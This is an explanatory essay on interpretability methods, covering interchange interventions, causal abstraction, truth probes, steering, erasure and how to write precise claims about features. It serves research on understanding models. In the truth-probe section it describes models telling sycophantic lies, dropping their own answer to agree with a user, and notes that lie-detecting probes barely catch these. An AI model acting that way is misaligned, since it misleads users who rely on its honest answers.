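Copying the state from a crimson run into a scarlet run distinguishes between the two descriptions, but copying it from a blue run does not, because blue is neither red nor scarlet. Copying it from a scarlet run into a crimson run also fails to distinguish between them, because the second state still detects the crimson and the network pecks under both descriptions.

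The blue swap is still worth making, because the crimson swap would change nothing either if the state records red or if the network ignores the state altogether. If the blue swap stops the pecking and the crimson swap doesn't, the state matters and "scarlet" is too narrow. The state might still record something broader than red, such as any warm colour, and an orange source would help to test that.

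### Causal abstraction

The same idea extends from one state to a whole algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), an algorithm is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A map $\tau$ translates the network's internal states into values of those variables, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

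$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $L$ is the network and $H$ is the algorithm. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

In one of their examples, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Earlier experiments could not match these steps to individual neurons in a trained network. Rotating the space of activations made the match possible, because each variable could then correspond to a direction that combined many neurons.

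Real networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report how often the match holds. The usual score, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, is interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

A description at the wrong level can still score high. Suppose the state in our example records red, and we test 1,000 swaps. In 950, we exchange states between scarlet and blue runs. In the other 50, we copy a crimson state into a scarlet run. "Red" scores 100% and "scarlet" scores 95%, but "scarlet" fails on all 50 crimson swaps. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for the swaps where the two descriptions give different predictions.

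### Redirecting the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) used swaps of this kind on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels seemed to be active wherever the cheese was. The experimenters replaced the activity in those eleven with activity from another maze, then checked which move the agent preferred at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same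 place.

The difference is good evidence that the channels affect the agent's moves by carrying information about the cheese's location. We wouldn't expect the first figure to reach 100%, because cheese in a new place may require the same move. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information about the maze.

The experimenters then changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network to a large positive value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing all eleven channels steered the agent slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the experimenters didn't find.

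The agent was still drawn to the top right corner. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path there, and it sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. The experimenters also built one vector from the difference in activity with and without cheese, and another from mazes that extended further into the top right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent seek cheese less, and adding the corner vector made it go to the corner more. Doing both at once had both effects. But adding the cheese vector didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector didn't weaken the pull to the corner. An experimenter who had tried only these last two changes would have wrongly concluded that the vectors were unrelated to the agent's goals.

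"Wants the cheese" and "wants the corner" are therefore both incomplete descriptions. Predictions of whether the agent would reach the cheese were right 82.4% of the time when based on three measures of distance, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the experimenters accounted for the number of steps. A better description is that the agent tends to go to the cheese when it is close by, even if walls make the route long, and otherwise heads for the top right.

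These interventions establish that the channels track a location, but not what has to be at that location. To learn whether the channels respond only to cheese or to any small object, an experimenter would have to put a different small object in the maze.

### Probes for truth

A location is easy to change without changing much else, but truth is harder to change on its own because true statements also tend to be familiar, plausible and widely believed. Researchers have trained probes that use a language model's activity to tell true statements from false ones, and they disagree about which of these properties the probes detect.

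In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first looked for the activity in Meta's LLaMA-2 models that affects a model's judgement of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, asked whether it was true, and copied in activity from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Some of the most influential activity was at the end of the statement, where the model could have combined the city with the country. They trained their probes on activity from that position.

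This swap can't show that the activity represents truth, because Toronto is also closely associated with Canada. The table shows how several rival descriptions differ in their predictions.

| Statement | True? | Probable wording? | Commonly believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | Less so | Yes |
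| A popular misconception | No | Often | Yes |

The second statement has probable wording because a language model that reads "Paris is not in" expects "France" more than any other country.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier set of probes failed on statements containing "not". Such a probe may detect whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth in ordinary statements but is the opposite of truth in negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated versions. The results depended on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on ordinary statements and got nearly every negated one backwards. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. A researcher who looked at only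 one layer could have concluded either that the probes detect truth or that they detect whether the city and country belong together.

Marks and Tegmark avoided the problem by training probes on statements about cities together with their negations. On negated statements about Spanish words, which were not in the training data, the probes' accuracy was 96% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% for the 70-billion-parameter one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words of the same statements instead of the model's activity, and it scored 50%, no better than guessing. So the probes weren't relying on wording alone. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell probable text from improbable text, and these did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets where true statements tended to be improbable.

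Common belief is harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that these can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". A misconception that most people hold but the model doesn't could separate them. The dataset TruthfulQA pairs misconceptions with correct answers, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA could do well there but worse than chance on a differently structured dataset. The probe wasn't tracking common belief, but it may have learned to detect misconceptions rather than truth. Training probes on several datasets greatly improved transfer in newer models (by 42 and 33 percentage points on two other datasets for Mistral-7B) but hardly helped in GPT-2.

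Other transfer tests have given mixed results. Poulis and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bao and others in which probes transferred well to logical variations of a statement but less well to general-knowledge questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

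The same probes barely detected sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did about as badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, true statements counted as lies because the user expected false ones. The near-chance result fits neither a probe for truth, which should have ranked the statements backwards and scored close to 0, nor a probe for doing what the user expected, which should have scored close to 1.

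Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains, and it worked well on each of them. They conclude that the model has both general and narrow truth directions, so a probe that fails to transfer may have found a narrow one. But, as they note, a single probe could also succeed on every domain by adding several narrow directions together. If the probe also worked on a domain left out of its training, that would be stronger evidence of a general direction.

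For simple factual statements in larger models, "truth" describes what the best probes detect better than "wording" or "probability" does. But "truth" is too broad a label for probes that miss lies told to please a user.

### What steering leaves open

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions affected the model's judgements. They added a direction to the model's internal activity as it processed false statements about Spanish words, then measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

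Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from probable and improbable text that contained no facts, and it scored 0.70. This direction detected truth poorly but could still make the model treat falsehoods as true. They suggest that this happened because true statements about Spanish words were also more probable than false ones. The steering result therefore fits both "truth" and "probable text" as descriptions of the direction.

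An interchange intervention could test whether the direction carries truth or probability. The experimenter would use "Paris is not in France" as the base and "Paris is not in Japan" as the source, and copy only the activity along the direction from the source to the base. If the direction carries truth, the value changes from false to true, and the model should become more likely to call the base statement true. If it carries probability, the value falls, and the model should become less likely to call the statement true.

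As with the "John" neuron, a direction's effect on the output doesn't show which inputs normally activate it. Steering also often sets the direction to values that the network would never produce by itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) therefore treats the Golden Gate Bridge latent's effect on Claude as separate evidence from what activates it. A latent that fires for every famous landmark could still push the model towards naming the Golden Gate Bridge.

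The choice of test can also make a narrow direction look more effective in steering experiments. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model while it answered factual questions. Most narrow directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly reduced it. This does not establish that the model uses only the narrow directions, because factual questions suit directions derived from factual statements, and the general direction also included variation related to sycophancy.

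### What erasing leaves open

Erasing a direction seems to avoid the problem of unnatural values, since it removes a signal instead of imposing one. If the model then does worse, the signal was probably useful. But as Harding noted, the erasure may also have removed a confounding property.

Suppose a model represents truth and common belief along directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If we remove everything along the truth direction, the remaining part of the belief direction has length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. This weakens the belief signal by 40%, so a drop in performance could be due to the lost truth signal or the weakened belief signal. The problem is worse if every true statement in the examples is also widely believed. A method that removes everything a linear probe could use to tell those statements apart by truth will also remove everything it could use to tell them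 apart by belief.

A researcher can reduce the problem by measuring what else the erasure removed. Using popular misconceptions as test cases, they could check with one probe whether the model still represents truth and with another whether it still represents common belief. If it still represents common belief but can no longer judge statements correctly, truth is the better explanation.

Ying and colleagues used erasure to study generality. They removed the activity that predicted one kind of truth, such as definitions, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still worked perfectly on the kind of truth they were trained on. They transferred well to some other kinds and failed completely on others, and which kinds they transferred to depended on which kind had been erased. This suggests that some directions are shared by several kinds of truth but not all, so there are levels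 of generality between "truth" and "truth about definitions". It doesn't show that the model uses those directions, because the test only measures what probes can read.

The choice of task also limits the conclusion. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a direction might represent truth when the model labels statements but not when it talks to a user. Yetman objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation. But for someone deciding how widely a lie detector will work, the narrower claim may be the only one the evidence supports.

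### When every algorithm fits

Interchange interventions have a deeper weakness if the researcher may choose any map between the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
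- At every layer, some internal state would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second assumption. If a layer's activity is different for every input, it identifies the input as a serial number would. A complicated enough map can then match that activity to whatever the algorithm would compute for the input. After a swap, the map can also supply an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The researcher would then be crediting the network with computation that the map performs.

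Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights, even though they couldn't do the task. With a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the match was nearly perfect only once the model had finished training.

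With an unrestricted map, "red" and "scarlet" could both score 100% on the same network, as long as each was part of an algorithm that gave the right outputs. Philosophers had a similar problem with Sophie, where an artificial enough variable met every standard for a good cause.

Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, though researchers have found non-linear storage in small networks. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined to prefer linear maps because the maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's performance, but they can't give a formal reason for this preference.

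### Judging an explanation by new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when only a very strange map connects the two, but they deny that every such claim explains much. Researchers have usually seen only a small part of what a model does and want to know what it will do next, so on this view they should judge an explanation by how well it generalizes to new inputs.

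Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike when one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within some narrower range. Trying arrows therefore tests both the algorithm and how generally we described its variables.

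Sutter and colleagues also think generalization matters. Their flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared during fitting. An ordinary random split between training and test data would therefore not have revealed this problem. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples.

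The researcher therefore has to choose held-out inputs for which the descriptions give different predictions. In the colour example, the researcher would fit each description's map on scarlet and blue chips only, then test both maps on crimson. For a truth direction, the researcher could fit the map on statements about cities and test it on misconceptions and sycophantic answers. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

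A flexible enough map might itself learn that crimson is a kind of red, so good generalization could still come from the map rather than the network. A useful check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If that map also predicts the results of the crimson swaps, the original map's success is little evidence of what the trained network learned.

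## Writing the claim with its tested range

If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activity, researchers might write that refusal "is decodable from" the layer or that the model "represents" refusal there. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, accept only the first wording, because the probe doesn't show what the model does with the information. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, researchers can report that effect for the conditions they tested. They can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might have the same effect.

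Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims (47–54%, depending on how one treats conventional phrases) as stronger than the method supports. The figure is rough because language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately about how strong the wording was. The verb "encodes" is an example of wording whose strength is hard to judge. The study's codebook lists it among the strongest claims, but the paper's checklist for researchers pairs it with mere association, so a writer who uses the word should define it.

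### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The table applies them to a feature for French text.

| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | French is "statistically encoded" in the activity | Some decoder predicts French better than a stated predictor that ignores the activity |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read French accurately | That type of decoder keeps its error below a stated limit |
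| 3. Identification | The researcher has found the network's own direction for French | The method recovers known directions, or meets conditions that guarantee recovery |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activity | The model behaves the same after the swap |
| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through a stated pathway | Removing or adding the feature changes behaviour through that pathway |
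| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account explains the computation | It predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

Evidence for one level doesn't establish another, even a lower one. At level 2, the result depends on the decoder. Suppose a network stores two independent properties in one number, adding 1 for French and subtracting 1 for computer code. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, the best linear probe explains only half of the variation in either property. A decoder that reads positive values as French and negative values as code explains about 99%. A linear probe's poor fit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent French.

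Good reconstruction is also weak evidence for level 3. In a test with 3,200 known directions, two common sparse autoencoder designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activity but closely matched only three of the directions. At level 5, the size of the effect matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which switching off one French-text neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

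The levels grade the strength of a claim but not the generality of its description, so a claim needs both a level and a tested description. For example, a researcher could show that a "French" feature affects the model's output and still be wrong to call it French, if removing it harms the model's Spanish as much as its French.

### Dead salmon

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

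Méloux and colleagues trace the problem to questions that the evidence leaves open. In their smallest example, a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and its output is on if either component is on. The explanations "A produces the output", "B produces the output" and "both do" all reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple. An experimenter can settle the matter by switching on one component at a time while the input is off. Either component turns the output on, so both belong in the explanation. Until someone runs that experiment, Méloux and colleagues would have researchers report every explanation that fits.

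They also propose a test against random networks. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and applies the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network. If $k$ of them score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT with probes for whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. The test measures what training added, so the layers may still contain the information. Words such as "awful" can remain readable after passing through random layers.

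Heap, Lawson and colleagues found a similar problem with labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and randomised language models, then had another model describe the latents and predict from those descriptions where they fired. The predictions often scored similarly for both kinds of model, especially larger ones. Latents from the randomised models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In later layers, latents from the ordinary models responded to a wider range of tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

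Some tests do distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries that scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing the board from the activity of a chess-playing network, compared with 0.01 for a randomised network. But even a large difference from random networks doesn't favour "French" over "Romance languages", because each rival description needs its own test.

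### An invented example

In an invented example, a latent in a language model fires strongly on French text. It may track only French, Romance languages in general, or any language other than English. Testing it on Spanish text would distinguish the first description from the other two, and testing it on German text would distinguish the third from the first two.

The researcher takes 300 English news passages, each from a different article. Translators put every passage into French. They also divide the passages evenly among Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and again among German, Turkish and Japanese, so each of these six languages gets 100 passages. Using translations keeps the topics the same across the groups. Before looking at the results, the researcher decides how strong an activation has to be to count as firing.

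| Passages | Fired | Silent | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 291 | 9 | 97% |
| Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | 276 | 24 | 92% |
| German, Turkish and Japanese | 6 | 294 | 2% |
| English | 3 | 297 | 1% |

Of the three original descriptions, only "Romance languages" fits the results. A latent that tracked only French should have barely fired on the second group, and one that tracked every language other than English should have fired on most of the third.

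The rate that decides between "French" and "Romance languages" is $\hat p = 276/300 = 0.92$. With $n=300$ and $z=1.96$, a standard 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

which runs from 88% to 95%. The separate rates for Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were 92%, 94% and 90%, so the average doesn't hide an exception.

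The interval accounts for chance in selecting the passages but not the languages. Even if these three were a random sample of the other Romance languages, three successes out of three would show with 95% confidence only that the latent responds to at least about 37% of those languages, so it might well not respond to Romanian.

The interval also doesn't account for the researcher's own choices in the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports thousands of defensible analyses of one model's behaviour on one task. The two most common conclusions attributed the behaviour to early layers and to late layers. Pairs of analyses disagreed 73% of the time, and 39.5% of the time when the conclusions came from only two broad classes, so even a vague claim needs checking. In our example, the researcher repeats the count with half and double the firing threshold. The 92% rises to 96% at half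 the threshold and falls to 85% at double, while the rate for German, Turkish and Japanese stays below 5%.

Next, the researcher switches the latent off. The model's prediction error rises by 4.0% on French, 3.1% on the other three Romance languages and 0.1% on everything else. Switching off other latents that fire as often changes the error by at most 0.2% on any group. If the error had risen only on French, the researcher would have had to describe the latent's effect more narrowly than its activity.

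### A poor claim and a good one

"This latent is the model's Romance-language feature" would be a poor claim, even though it uses the description that survived the tests. "The model's" implies that the model has no other such feature, and "Romance-language" covers dozens of languages and dialects that nobody tested. A reader also can't tell which rival descriptions the tests ruled out.

A better claim is:

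> In this model, the latent fires on 97% of translated news passages in French and 92% of those in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese (95% interval 88–95%). It fires on at most 2% of passages in German, Turkish, Japanese or the original English. Switching it off makes the model worse at predicting text in the four Romance languages. These results rule out "French only" and "any language other than English", but not "these four languages only" or "text with many words of Latin origin".

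The claim gives the description, the rivals excluded, the rivals not excluded and the range of inputs. It doesn't reach level 3, because a dictionary of another size might split the latent. It doesn't reach level 6 either, because the researcher would have to predict the effects of new interventions, perhaps on Catalan text, before running them.

*Position* (2026), a paper on using AI for scientific discovery, recommends stating at least one result that would refute each claim about a mechanism. For the wider claim about Romance languages, that result could be no response to Romanian. For the rival claim about Latin vocabulary, it could be no response to English legal prose full of Latin-derived words.

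Published labels often depend on a cut-off that readers need to know. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) counts a frequently active feature as French-specific if at least half of the sequences on which it fires are French. Our latent fired on 576 passages, of which 291 (50.5%) were French. It would meet this cut-off even though it fired on nearly every Spanish, Italian and Portuguese passage, but only because our test set had as many French passages as Spanish, Italian and Portuguese ones combined.

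*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule, under which a latent's firing rate in every other language had to be less than half its highest rate. It found 540 language-specific latents among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. A latent that fired on 40% of French tokens and 19% of Spanish ones could still count as specific to French. Giving both rates shows the reader that it also fires on Spanish.

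### Graded and mixed descriptions

Suppose the latent had instead fired on 97% of French passages, 70% of Italian, 55% of Spanish and 40% of Portuguese. The label "French" would wrongly predict no firing on 55% of the Spanish passages, and "Romance languages" would wrongly predict firing on the other 45%. When the rates fall well between the two labels' predictions, and their intervals exclude both, the researcher should report a graded description, with the rate for each group, much like the curve for how far a trained behaviour spreads.

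Before reporting a rate, it helps to look for a pattern in the exceptions. If the latent fired on every Spanish passage with a certain verb ending and on no others, mentioning the ending would describe the latent better than a rate of 55%.

Sometimes the categories overlap. "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, collected 70 such sentences. In most layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the activity for these sentences lay between the averages for the two languages, and from the fourth layer on it was closer to the Spanish average. When a supposed Portuguese detector fires on such a sentence, the result is neither a success nor a mistake, so the researcher should count these sentences separately.

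A mixed description joins separate conditions with "or". If our latent also fired on English recipes, the researcher could try recipes without borrowed words such as "sauté" and "purée". If it did not fire on those, that would suggest it responds to the borrowed words, and a single description might still fit. If it fired on recipes of every kind but on no other English text, "Romance languages or recipes" would be more accurate than a broad concept invented to cover both.

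### When to stop

A researcher can nearly always think of another rival label, so the decision the label will inform has to determine when to stop testing. Suppose a company wants to use the latent to send French messages to a French-speaking team, and its customers write only in English, French and German. The labels "French" and "Romance languages" would lead the company to route every message the same way, so it has no reason to run a test that separates them. It would need that test if it began to serve customers who write in Spanish.

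The same reasoning applies to the other requirements on a claim. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model requires more exact knowledge of its features than sorting inputs into two classes does, and that editing a single fact stored in the model requires the most exact knowledge.

When the rival claims would lead to different actions, the researcher can estimate the cost of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the company has a second team for all Romance languages and expects 1,000 messages in Romanian next year. If there is a 40% chance that the latent misses Romanian, and each misdirected message costs £2, the expected loss is $0.4\times1{,}000\times2=£800$. Even a perfect test would save at most £800 on average, so a £2,000 test isn't worth running. It could be worth running if a single mistake could be very expensive, as when the latent is part of a safety monitor and the untested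 cases include attacks.

Stopping for this reason is not evidence for the researcher's preferred description. The written claim should still list the remaining rival descriptions, because someone else may use the latent for a decision that depends on which description is correct.
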